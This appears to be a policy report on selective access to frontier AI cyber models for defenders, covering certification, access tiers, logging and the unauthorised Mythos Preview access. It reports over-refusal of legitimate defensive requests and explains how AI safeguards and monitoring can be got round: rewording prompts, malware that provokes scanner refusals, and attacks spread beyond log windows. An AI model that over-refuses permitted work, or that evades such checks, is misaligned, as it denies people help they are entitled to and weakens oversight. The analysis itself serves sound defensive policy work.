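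Independent researchers have a different complaint. They have the skill to use the model, and they earn money by finding flaws before anyone else does. Glasswing didn't drive them out of work. According to Mosk, those who moved from the Glasswing firms' code to other companies' code were as likely as before to find a flaw in a given month, although counting reports doesn't show whether the new reports paid as well as the old ones.

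IAPS admits that access tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and that badly designed tiers could lead to lawsuits. It asks developers to be open about how they choose who gets access. Publishing a ranking method would let a rejected applicant see whether the developer had treated a similar company differently, though it would not create more places.

### Early access as a commercial advantage

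Security companies compete partly on the quality of their tools, so a developer that gives one of them access first may help it win customers. CrowdStrike has already used access as a selling point. CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models* reports that the company's technology chief told partner resellers and service firms that they would benefit from its "knowledge, access and expertise", though the service in question used frontier models other than Mythos.

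A software maker in the programme can also fix its own products before its rivals fix theirs. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that the programme could break US antitrust law in two ways. First, sharing technical information in a private group might lead powerful companies to act alike in the market. Second, a court might see the programme as a joint refusal to deal, in which companies agree to keep something valuable from their competitors. American courts treat some such agreements as illegal without weighing their benefits.

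The antitrust argument about refusal to deal looks weaker than the one about sharing information. The first needs evidence that the members agreed to keep their rivals out, but Anthropic chose the members itself, and a supplier acting alone is usually free to choose its customers. The second depends on what the members share. Sharing details of a flaw in Linux helps everyone who uses Linux, but sharing product plans or prices would be a serious problem. IAPS suggested in 2025 that governments could protect such groups from antitrust action, within limits narrow enough to avoid favouring established companies.

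The programme would give its members a commercial advantage even if it were entirely legal. Mosk's comparison group includes nine cybersecurity vendors that were not Glasswing members at the launch. Some of them may have joined in June, and any security firm has been able to apply to Anthropic since October, so the members' exclusive lead lasted six months at most. But customers can stay with a security supplier for years, so members may keep the customers they won in those months after the lead has ended.

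A developer could reduce the problem by admitting close competitors at the same time if they are equally secure and have similar reach. This would make the group larger and a leak more likely, but it would also protect the competitors' customers.

### Whether protection reaches everyone else

Supporters of selective access reply that most people benefit without having access themselves. When Apple fixes a flaw, every iPhone owner who installs the update is safer. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept this point despite their criticisms, because the partners' systems are so widely used. Security suppliers can also pass on protection to their customers. By September 2026, the partners in OpenAI's programme had announced more than 35 products and services that use its security models.

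This is the strongest reply for flaws in common commercial software, but governments own a lot of custom software that no outside vendor will fix. Better products also can't prevent every configuration mistake. IAPS reviewed five attacks or series of attacks on infrastructure, and in three of them the attackers used no major software flaw. In one of the three, the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, attackers got in through a remote-access system that had no second login check.

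Another reply is to pay for places for defenders who can't afford them. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. This list is much closer to the consequences rule than Glasswing's first list was. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) reports that the pledge came a week after more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, published an open letter urging AI developers to offer access and practical help, especially to critical infrastructure.

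OpenAI also began a trial with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares security information among thousands of American public bodies. The first participants, from the public sector and water systems, get training and hands-on help along with the model. In December OpenAI added $25 million in cloud credits and an offer of on-site engineers for essential services, according to *Enterprise cyber adoption needs hands on the ground* (O'Shei, 2026).

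The subsidies make access cheaper but don't guarantee it. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that they may get neither the subsidy nor access to the model. OpenAI approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, but those that want the stronger Red tier must apply and pay the standard price. A six-month subsidy may also end before a slow organisation has learned to use the tool.

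Testing as a service, as in Scheme D, could help organisations that should never have direct access. A water utility doesn't need to operate a dangerous model, or protect its login, if a trusted team attacks the utility's systems and explains what to fix. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that governments provide similar services directly, as CISA already does with more conventional security checks.

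A utility that uses an outside security testing service has to let the testers into its most sensitive systems. If an intelligence agency runs the service, clients may fear that it will keep the flaws it finds for its own hacking. A private company has less reason to do that but may charge more than a small utility can pay, so the service would probably need public money to reach the organisations with the most to gain from it.

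## Certifying that a defender can be trusted

Once a developer has decided to give water utilities or open-source maintainers first access, certification is how it checks that a particular applicant belongs to one of those groups and can be trusted with the model. "Trusted" can mean that applicants are who they claim to be, that they have permission to test a given system, that they are competent, that their own systems are secure, or that they intend to defend and not attack. Evidence for one of these may not support another. For example, an extortionist may have a genuine passport and excellent technical skills, so proof of identity and competence doesn't establish intent.

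### Five things a certificate might attest

Identity is the easiest thing to check, using a photo ID for an individual or registration details for an organisation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both start with it. The check ties an account to someone the provider can ban or report to the police, and makes it harder to return after a ban. It reveals little about what that person will do. A criminal with no record can pass under their own name, and others can use a stolen passport or pay somebody to apply for them. Registering a company is cheap and quick in many countries, so it doesn't show that the company does any security work.

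Security testers need permission for each job, and the usual evidence of it is a contract. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets rules for CHECK, the UK government's scheme for approving penetration-testing companies. It requires the tester and the customer to agree first on the system, the threats to it, its components and the types of test. The final report then lists which machines were in and out of scope. An AI company could ask applicants for a similar document, but they might forge it, or the customer who signed it might not own the servers.

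Even a genuine contract doesn't limit where an exploit works. If a tester has permission to attack one company's firewall and the model finds a new flaw in it, an exploit for that flaw will work against everyone who bought the same firewall. People who look for flaws in open-source code on their own computers don't need anyone's permission, so always requiring a contract would also shut out some very useful defenders.

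A certifier can judge competence from exams, professional titles, work history and public credit for discovered flaws. Competence matters because penetration tests can break things, and the NCSC makes testers warn customers that no test is free of risk. But checking it protects only against accidents and wasted access, since a skilled criminal would pass the exam too. Credit for discovered flaws is becoming weaker evidence of skill, because an applicant may have relied on a good AI model. It still shows that the applicant reported the flaws, which is some evidence of good intentions.

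The security of an applicant's own systems matters because anyone who breaks into them may also gain access to the model. The usual evidence is a certificate, such as Cyber Essentials Plus, for which an assessor tests a British company's basic protections, or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Each certificate covers particular systems at a particular time, so it is irrelevant if staff use the model from a laptop outside those systems. Audits also differ in quality. *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), explains that CSA refuses to accept SOC 2 Type II, a common kind of audit report, in place of its own certificate because these audits vary in scope and rigour.

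Developers most want to know how an applicant will use the tools, but they have the least evidence about this. An applicant can describe their planned work, and a certifier can look into their employer, owners, references and criminal record, but these checks only cover the past. Someone with a clean record may be dishonest but never have been caught, and an honest employee may later need money or come under pressure from a government. No certificate can rule out misuse, so developers also have to monitor what people do once they have access.

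A useful certificate would therefore list which of the five things the certifier checked, how, and on what date. An AI company could then ask for more checks as the risk rises. Someone who wants help analysing malware might need only a confirmed identity, while someone who wants to test a bank's live network by attacking it should need all five.

### What existing schemes check

Security companies have faced vetting for years, because their customers let them break into sensitive systems.

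CREST, a non-profit industry body, accredits companies in several countries. It examines their operating procedures, staff security and training, testing methods, and data security. According to its *Accreditation overview*, CREST asks applicants for policies, sample contracts, proof of insurance and any certificates they hold, and promises feedback within six weeks. It may visit the company but works mainly from documents. Accreditation is therefore better evidence that a company has sensible rules than that its staff follow them.

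CHECK examines the work itself more closely. The NCSC approves individual testers as well as companies, and each tester needs a professional title and at least SC clearance, a government background check. A company's contracts must allow it to give the NCSC a copy of the test report, so the agency can inspect what the testers did. Companies must carry out CHECK tests regularly to stay in the scheme.

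Singapore makes vetting compulsory through its *Cybersecurity Act 2018*, which forbids anyone to provide certain security services without a licence. Licensing began in April 2022 for two of these services, penetration testing and the monitoring of other organisations' networks (CSA, 2022). CSRO, which issues the licences, says in *Penetration Testing Service Licence* that freelancers and resellers need them too. When several companies in a group work for the same client, each needs its own licence. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2022) explains that licensing only one of the companies involved would undermine the scheme.

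| | CREST accreditation | CHECK | Singapore's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company details | Named staff, registered with the NCSC | Details of the business and its officers |
| Permission | Sample contracts | A scope agreed with the customer for every test | A duty to obey the law against computer misuse |
| Competence | Testing methods and staff training | Professional titles at two levels | Relevant qualifications or experience |
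| Own security | Security policies and any certificates | Cyber Essentials Plus | Cyber Trust mark (Tier 3) or ISO 27001, after a grace period to the end of 2026 |
| Purpose | Codes of conduct and a conflict-of-interest policy | Security clearance | Officers must be "fit and proper" |

A conviction doesn't automatically disqualify an officer in Singapore. CSRO considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the officer is responsible for.

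It is much harder to establish whether any of this prevents misuse. The evidence from Singapore is more about the burden than the benefit. Seventeen companies, associations and individuals responded to the CSA's latest consultation and generally supported higher standards. Some said that small firms and freelancers would struggle to get the new security certificate in time, and suggested letting them prove their security in other ways. The CSA promised to study the idea but kept its deadline.

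CREST's best-known episode is a failure from 2020, when The Register, a technology news site, revealed that someone had posted exam cheat sheets and training material from NCC Group, a large CREST member, on the code-sharing site GitHub. CREST's chairman temporarily stepped aside and a former police officer investigated, according to Vumetric's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020). Some of The Register's sources had little confidence in the inquiry because NCC Group had close links to CREST.

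PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that the inquiry took a year and concerned events on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. NCC Group (2021) stressed that it had found no evidence that any NCC candidate gained an unfair advantage. Outsiders can't easily check this, because CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, which angered many in the profession (Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021)). Muncaster, in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, points out that a certificate loses value for everyone once people believe that others are gaming the process. The delay may worry an AI company more, because the problem took at least six years to become public, and a restricted AI model would be obsolete long before then.

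CREST now also accredits penetration testers for responsible use of AI. Simpson (2026) announced the accreditation in July, with rules on governance, human oversight and transparency. Simpson also said 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI. Ten companies had qualified by September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The accreditation is meant to reassure those companies' customers, but an AI developer could also use it as evidence of how an applicant supervises its staff.

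Relying on these schemes' past performance is a problem because criminals have never needed a CREST certificate to break into a computer, and so have had little reason to seek one. If the certificate gave access to a model that writes exploits, it would be very valuable to them, and a check that was good enough for honest companies might fail badly.

### Who should do the checking

The AI company can do the checks itself, or leave them to a government agency or an accredited third party. Each has information the others lack, but also an incentive to decide badly.

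| | AI company | Government agency | Accredited third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows what the model can do and how the applicant has used it | Can consult criminal records and intelligence | Knows the profession and can inspect an applicant closely |
| Conflicts of interest | Sells to applicants and may compete with some | May favour allies, or want flaws for its own hacking | Often depends on fees from those it certifies |
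| Cost | The company pays, and can automate simple checks | Taxpayers or applicants pay, and decisions may be slow | Applicants pay, but several AI companies can use the result |
| Appeal | Whatever the company offers | The law can guarantee one | Often back to the certifier |

AI companies do most of the checking at present. They can do it quickly, and they can see how an applicant has used their ordinary models, which may be better evidence of the applicant's purpose than any application form. But a company that wants a large customer has a reason to overlook that customer's weak security, and a rival whose application is rejected will suspect a commercial motive even when there is none.

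The US government briefly took on the job of certification in June 2026, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A government can check things that nobody else can and give applicants legal rights, but it can also keep its rules secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the White House's framework, while open-source developers largely haven't. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the government's list of trusted partners as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, though companies were confused about how the list works. IAPS had suggested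 a smaller role, in which the government evaluates models, writes guidance and rewards developers for helping important defenders.

A third party such as CREST avoids both the developer's sales targets and the government's politics. CREST recommends third-party certification, arguing that good self-regulation can make up for lighter government regulation, although it would gain business if governments agreed. Its weakness is that it depends on its members' fees. Competition between certifiers could make this worse, because applicants would go to the most lenient one.

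No single certifier is good at all five checks. A third party could verify identity, competence and the applicant's own security, which change slowly, and the customer could confirm permission for each job. The AI company would judge purpose from how the applicant uses the model, and the government would warn it about particular people. This would take longer to set up than the present system, but a mistake or a bribe at one organisation would do less damage.

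### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation, has proposed dividing some of this work among American institutions. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) responds to Executive Order 14409 and its plan for "trusted partners". FAS objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess who qualifies. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for measuring the models' hacking ability and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes.

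The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US technical standards, would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means judging an organisation by what it does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software, rather than by its size or connections.

For the second, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres. These are research organisations that do long-term work for the government. FAS names four candidates:

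- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres would assess how the government evaluates AI models, and federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. FAS takes this arrangement from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor tests a service against published requirements, and federal officials decide whether to authorise it.

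The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. The centres' agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. FAS had raised this conflict of interest a month earlier in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complaining that AI safety claims still depend on developers' own tests or on assessors the developers choose.

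The centres would be much less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. A centre that relies on defence contracts may be reluctant to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong.

The proposal also leaves a gap in certification, because the centres would review evaluations of models but not applications from defenders. A water company could use NIST's criteria to judge whether it qualified, but officials would still make the decision. Under a process closer to FedRAMP's, an independent assessor would check each applicant against the criteria and send the findings to the officials.

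Criminals could read published criteria too. This is less dangerous if the criteria depend on what an applicant does, because a gang can forge a document far more easily than it can run a power station. A gang could still fairly easily set up a small security consultancy as a front, so small consultancies would need closer checks.

### Screening 10,000 applicants

A fairly accurate check can still admit malicious applicants and reject many honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, 100 of them malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. It would admit 10 malicious applicants and reject 495 honest ones.

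| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people rejected, 495 are honest, or about 85%. This happens because honest applicants are so common that a small error rate affects many of them. A developer that assumed a rejected applicant was a criminal would therefore usually be wrong.

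About one in 940 of those admitted is malicious, ten people in all. That rate would be excellent for many products, but here the harm depends on what those ten people do. Any one of them could use an exploit against thousands of organisations or sell the model's answers to other criminals.

The ten malicious applicants who pass the check are also likely to be more skilled than the rest. Suppose that 90 of the 100 malicious applicants are amateurs and ten are professionals with good forged papers. If the check stops 88 amateurs and two professionals, its operator can truthfully report a 90% success rate, but eight of the ten malicious applicants it admits are professionals.

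Certification is weaker if rejected applicants can return under new names. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an applicant who tries seven times has about a 52% chance of getting in. Detecting repeat applicants may help more than making each check slightly stricter.

Suppose a stricter check stopped 99% of malicious applicants but rejected 20% of honest ones. It would admit one malicious user instead of ten, and turn away 1,980 honest applicants instead of 495. That is 165 more honest people rejected for each additional malicious user stopped. The stricter check is better if a malicious user does more than 165 times as much harm as an honest user does good. This seems quite likely for a model that can take over a company's network but doubtful for help with reading malware, so a developer should use different checks for different access tiers.

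In practice nobody knows these error rates. A certifier finds out that it admitted a criminal only if that person is caught, and it rarely learns that a person it rejected was honest. It could roughly estimate how often it wrongly admits people by paying testers to apply with false papers and counting how many get through.

### Expiry, appeal and recognition between companies

The five things a certificate might cover go out of date at different speeds. A person's identity rarely changes, while permission to test a system ends with the contract. A company's security can fail after one bad software update. CREST membership lasts a year, with a lighter check at renewal. Singapore, by contrast, is lengthening its licences from the two years stated in CSRO's *Apply for Licence* to five. The CSA has also extended the deadline for reporting important changes, such as new officers and convictions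 for fraud or dishonesty, from 14 days to 30. A company with an unfit new officer may lose its licence, according to CSA's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers*.

Five years is too long for a certificate granting access to AI models, because one issued in 2026 would come to cover models far more dangerous than those the certifier had in mind. Yearly renewal would be more sensible, with a new check whenever the holder changes owner, suffers a break-in or wants a stronger model. If an individual applies through an employer, the certificate should expire when they leave that job.

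Appeals matter most to the 495 honest people whom the check rejects. If everyone rejected appealed, and the reviewers admitted 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, 396 honest people and four or five malicious ones would gain access. That would raise the number of malicious users by almost half, so more lenient review isn't enough, and an appeal needs better evidence than the first check.

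Singapore allows formal appeals under the Cybersecurity Act, and applicants identify the decision they are challenging on MDDI's *Form for Appeal Under Section 35 of the Cybersecurity Act*. CREST gives companies 90 days to correct an application and resubmit it without another fee. It also investigates clients' complaints about its members (CREST (2022)), which could help an AI company learn that an approved firm has behaved badly.

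Applicants can't correct a mistake unless they know what it is, but detailed reasons for a rejection can teach criminals how to pass. A certifier could always tell applicants which of the five checks they failed. It could fully explain problems with competence or security, and withhold details only when it doubts an applicant's identity or purpose.

A defender who wants models from two companies currently has to satisfy both. Suppose all 10,000 applicants apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that each company's check has the error rates above and makes its mistakes independently:

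| Arrangement | Malicious users who get into at least one company | Malicious users who get into both | Honest applicants shut out of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 19 | 1 | 25 |
| Each company accepts the other's approvals | 19 | 19 | 25 |
| One shared certifier | 10 | 10 | 495 |

If the two companies accept each other's approvals, honest applicants avoid a second set of paperwork, but a criminal who fools either company gets both models. A shared certifier would admit fewer criminals, but an honest applicant it wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply, so it would need a much better appeal process than either company needs now. The table treats the companies' checks as independent. In practice, a good forged passport might fool both, so the differences would be smaller than the table shows.

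The companies could begin by sharing results only from checks that are expensive to repeat and easy to describe, such as those on an applicant's own security. Each company would still judge the applicant's purpose for itself.

### Researchers without an employer or a public name

Most certification schemes suit companies better than independent researchers. In CHECK, a team leader must be a permanent employee of the testing company, and people normally need an employer or other sponsor to apply for British security clearance. But independent researchers are too important to leave out, especially because they help secure open-source software.

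Singapore licenses individuals at half the fee businesses pay, but it expects the same security certificate from both, which is hard on someone who works alone. An AI company could instead give a researcher a secure online workspace. The model's answers would never reach the researcher's own computer, so that computer's security would matter less. To show competence, the researcher could offer a list of flaws they found that software makers have confirmed, and references from the people who fixed them.

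Anonymous researchers are harder to certify. Some hide their names because they fear lawsuits from companies whose flaws they report, or because they live under governments that might force them to hand over what they find. An AI company would lose these researchers if it required a passport, but if it accepted any pseudonym, it couldn't stop banned users from returning under new names.

A third party could verify a researcher's identity and give the AI company only a pseudonym and a promise that nobody else has the same one. Platforms that pay people for reporting flaws are well placed to do this, since they already know many researchers' work and need a way to pay them. The third party would reveal the name only under conditions the researcher had accepted beforehand, such as clear evidence of an attack. Its list of names would be an obvious target for hackers and hostile governments, and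 a researcher who fears their own government may reasonably refuse to be on it.

Someone who won't reveal their name to anyone can still build a reputation under a pseudonym. Five years of confirmed reports would be hard to replace, so the pseudonym's owner has something to lose by misusing the model. That might justify giving them help with confirming and fixing flaws, but not access to a model that can attack live networks, where the harm from one betrayal could outweigh the value of the reputation.

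## Limiting, monitoring and withdrawing access

Certification can't guarantee that an approved defender will stay honest or keep a password safe, so a developer also has to limit what each access tier allows, watch how members use it and be able to cut them off quickly.

### How often safeguards block defenders

Developers need separate tiers mainly because their ordinary safeguards cannot reliably recognise defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they fail to, using 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

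The refusal rate was much higher for some of the most important tasks: 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response. The models never refused to help read logs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model that an attacker could also use, refused 6.6%.

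Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. These rates imply that only about one request in twenty used such words and that those requests account for about one refusal in eight, so most refusals must have had another cause. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used the overall meaning of a request scored 0.83, while one that used only the suspicious words and any claim of authorisation scored 0.57. Deleting a few words from a blocklist therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

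The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave the claim out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model sometimes answers a request on the second try after refusing it on the first, and only about 140 requests included the claim. But the result makes sense, because a model has no way to check whether the claim is true.

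The models in the study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's products. More recent evidence is anecdotal but consistent with the study. In Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner describes being blocked by Anthropic's coding tool in 2026 and approved for the Cyber Verification Program a few days later. After safeguards blocked its investigators in July, Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines.

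Attackers can also provoke refusals. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from a technology consultancy, describes malware containing forbidden-looking text, planted so that an AI scanner would refuse to examine the file. Some of that text concerns chemical or biological weapons. A tier that loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards may not help with such a file, so defenders still need conventional tools that don't refuse.

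Researchers disagree about what a better safeguard should be based on. Campbell and colleagues want models to infer the user's intent from more of the conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intentions and judging the technical content of the request. A developer would consider how directly the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how complex the work is, how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

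The second proposal is harder to get around, because a liar can change a cover story more easily than the substance of a request. But it gives the developer no way to distinguish a penetration tester from a thief who sends the same request, so the developer has to attach permission to the account.

### Five ways to give tiers different powers

A developer can build tiers in several ways, and can combine them:

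| Method | What changes | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed filters | The program that screens requests and answers lets more through for approved accounts | Low, since the developer can switch it for one account at a time | The model may still refuse because of its training |
| A model fine-tuned to refuse less | The model itself answers more requests | The developer has to train, test and host an extra model | Anyone who gets into an approved account meets little resistance |
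| Restricted tools | The model can't run commands or reach the internet, for example | Honest users lose the same abilities | Users can run the model's answers on their own machines |
| A supervised environment | Users work on a system that the developer controls and checks | Work is slower, and clients' confidential data sits on someone else's system | People can remember or photograph what they see |
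| Findings without the model | An operator runs the model and sends the client a report or a patch | The operator needs staff, or software it can trust to do the work | The operator learns the client's secrets, and the report can leak |

Relaxed filters are the easiest option to start with and to reverse. But they made almost no difference on the advanced requests OpenAI used to compare its models in August. Anthropic warns its approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

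A specially trained model solves this, but the developer has to repeat the training for each generation. In December 2026, OpenAI's newest general model was GPT-6.2 Astra, while its newest security model was still GPT-6 Cyber. Members may therefore have to choose between a model that refuses fewer requests and one that is more capable. The developer can also put filters around the security model to block the worst requests.

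Restricting a model's tools works best when the danger comes from what the model does rather than from the information it provides. A model without internet access can't attack a live website, but it can write an exploit that the user runs elsewhere. Crude limits, such as a cap on the number of requests, slow down criminals but also software makers with millions of lines of code to check.

Supervision is most useful for the riskiest work. A developer could let the model reach only the machines named in a testing contract and require a person to review any exploit before it leaves the testing environment. Waiting for that review would be too slow for a team fighting off an intruder.

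Anthropic asks customers to do part of this supervision. Organisations with Red Team Access must attest that they restrict outgoing network connections and use accounts on their own corporate domain. Anthropic depends on their honesty, and even an honest organisation may have made a mistake in its settings.

Services that give customers findings but no access to the model also need policing. Anthropic may remove a member that provides such a service to customers without specific approval for it.

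Access can also leak beyond the security team within an approved organisation. When Anthropic approves a large company, the company's administrator still has to choose which staff get the stronger tier. In the two higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit on users. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies.

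Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic lets organisations with Defense Access use only keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys from these organisations on 15 December.

### What logs can show

Logs let a developer connect requests that look harmless individually and notice when someone keeps trying to get around a safeguard. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

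Logs can also help detect stolen accounts. If a hospital's security team normally works office hours and asks about Windows servers, but its account is used to attack a foreign bank at night, someone else has probably stolen the login. Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule in June 2026, along with Fable 5. By default, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a member of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewer can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or must be kept by law.

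A patient attacker might spread an operation over more than 30 days. Logs also record only what passes through the model, so they can't show that a user later ran an exploit from another computer. They rarely show whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

### Why customers want no data kept

Many large organisations had been using AI models under zero data retention, which meant the provider kept no copies of their requests, and they were reluctant to give it up. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts. Some rules also limit who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports.

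Storing defenders' requests also puts them at risk, because the requests describe the layout of their networks and the flaws they haven't fixed yet. A developer that kept such requests from hundreds of defenders would be a very attractive target for spies and criminals, and one break-in could undo much of the good the programme had done.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun testing a system that would look for misuse across related requests without OpenAI keeping the data. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers had been complaining to both companies, so competition between them may not be the only reason for these changes. But competition does put pressure on developers to offer more privacy, and it could lead one of them to offer too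 little monitoring.

The two systems are similar in design. In both, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, and automated software reads them for signs of misuse. They differ in what happens next:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The full alert | The alert |
| What the developer's staff see | The type and severity of the problem, but not the conversation | No conversations, as the design requires no review by Anthropic's staff |
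| Who investigates | The customer, which may share evidence with OpenAI to appeal | The customer's own staff |

Sending the alert to the customer works well if the culprit is a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer wants to stop them and knows who should be using the account. It is useless if the customer is a front for criminals, because the alert then warns the suspects. OpenAI's version handles that case better. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, though it would be acting on a label it can't check for itself.

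Some customers may also lack the staff to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. A large bank can do this, but a small testing firm might leave alerts unread for days.

Anthropic normally requires human review of flagged activity in the Cyber Verification Program. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention may use the programme for internal work without retained logs, at least until the new system is available. *Covered Models* says that the safeguards which check requests as they arrive still apply to exempt customers, and that Anthropic can withdraw the exemption after misuse. Even so, some customers can use a model with loosened safeguards while Anthropic is less able to notice a slow attack. These customers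 are probably not criminal fronts, but they may have thousands of employees, and any employee with access could be careless with a password.

A developer could reasonably offer zero data retention for ordinary models and refuse it for the most permissive ones. OpenAI took roughly this position in its April warning about its permissive models. If customers can't share their data, a good compromise is for them to keep the logs in their own storage, as long as the developer still gets a signal and can suspend the account.

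### When to suspend a member

Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a member's access, and has wide discretion over when to do so. This lets it act quickly against a new kind of misuse, but an honest member can't tell in advance which unusual behaviour might lead to losing access.

Automated alerts alone are a poor basis for withdrawing access. In the example from the section on certification, a check admitted 9,405 honest applicants and ten malicious ones. Suppose monitoring software then flags 90% of the malicious members and 1% of the honest ones each month. In the first month, it would flag nine malicious members and 94 honest ones. If every alert led to a suspension, roughly ten of every eleven suspended members would be honest defenders, some possibly in the middle of responding to an attack.

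The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is and how easily the developer can undo a mistake:

- **Signs of a stolen login**, such as a new country and a sudden burst of requests, justify an immediate pause. The real owner can end it in minutes by signing in with a security key.
- **Work outside the agreed scope** justifies moving the account down to ordinary safeguards while a person asks for the testing contract.
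- **Confirmed misuse**, such as an attack without permission, a forged application or selling access, justifies expulsion and a warning to other developers.

Moving an account down a tier is often better than closing it, because a defender under attack keeps some help. The developer should also have staff available at all hours to restore access, since attacks can happen outside working hours.

An organisation can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that, after the US export-control directive of June 2026, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, still had the preview version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. A defender that relies on one restricted model for its daily work needs a plan for losing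 it suddenly.

### The Mythos Preview incident

A few people in a private group on the chat service Discord reportedly began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it.

A group of users gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos by using the access of one member, who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and guessing where the model was. Their guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune on 23 April, summarises this account from Bloomberg's reporting. According to Bloomberg, the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

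Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. As of late April, Anthropic hadn't confirmed exactly how the group got in or whether it had shut them out, VKTR reported.

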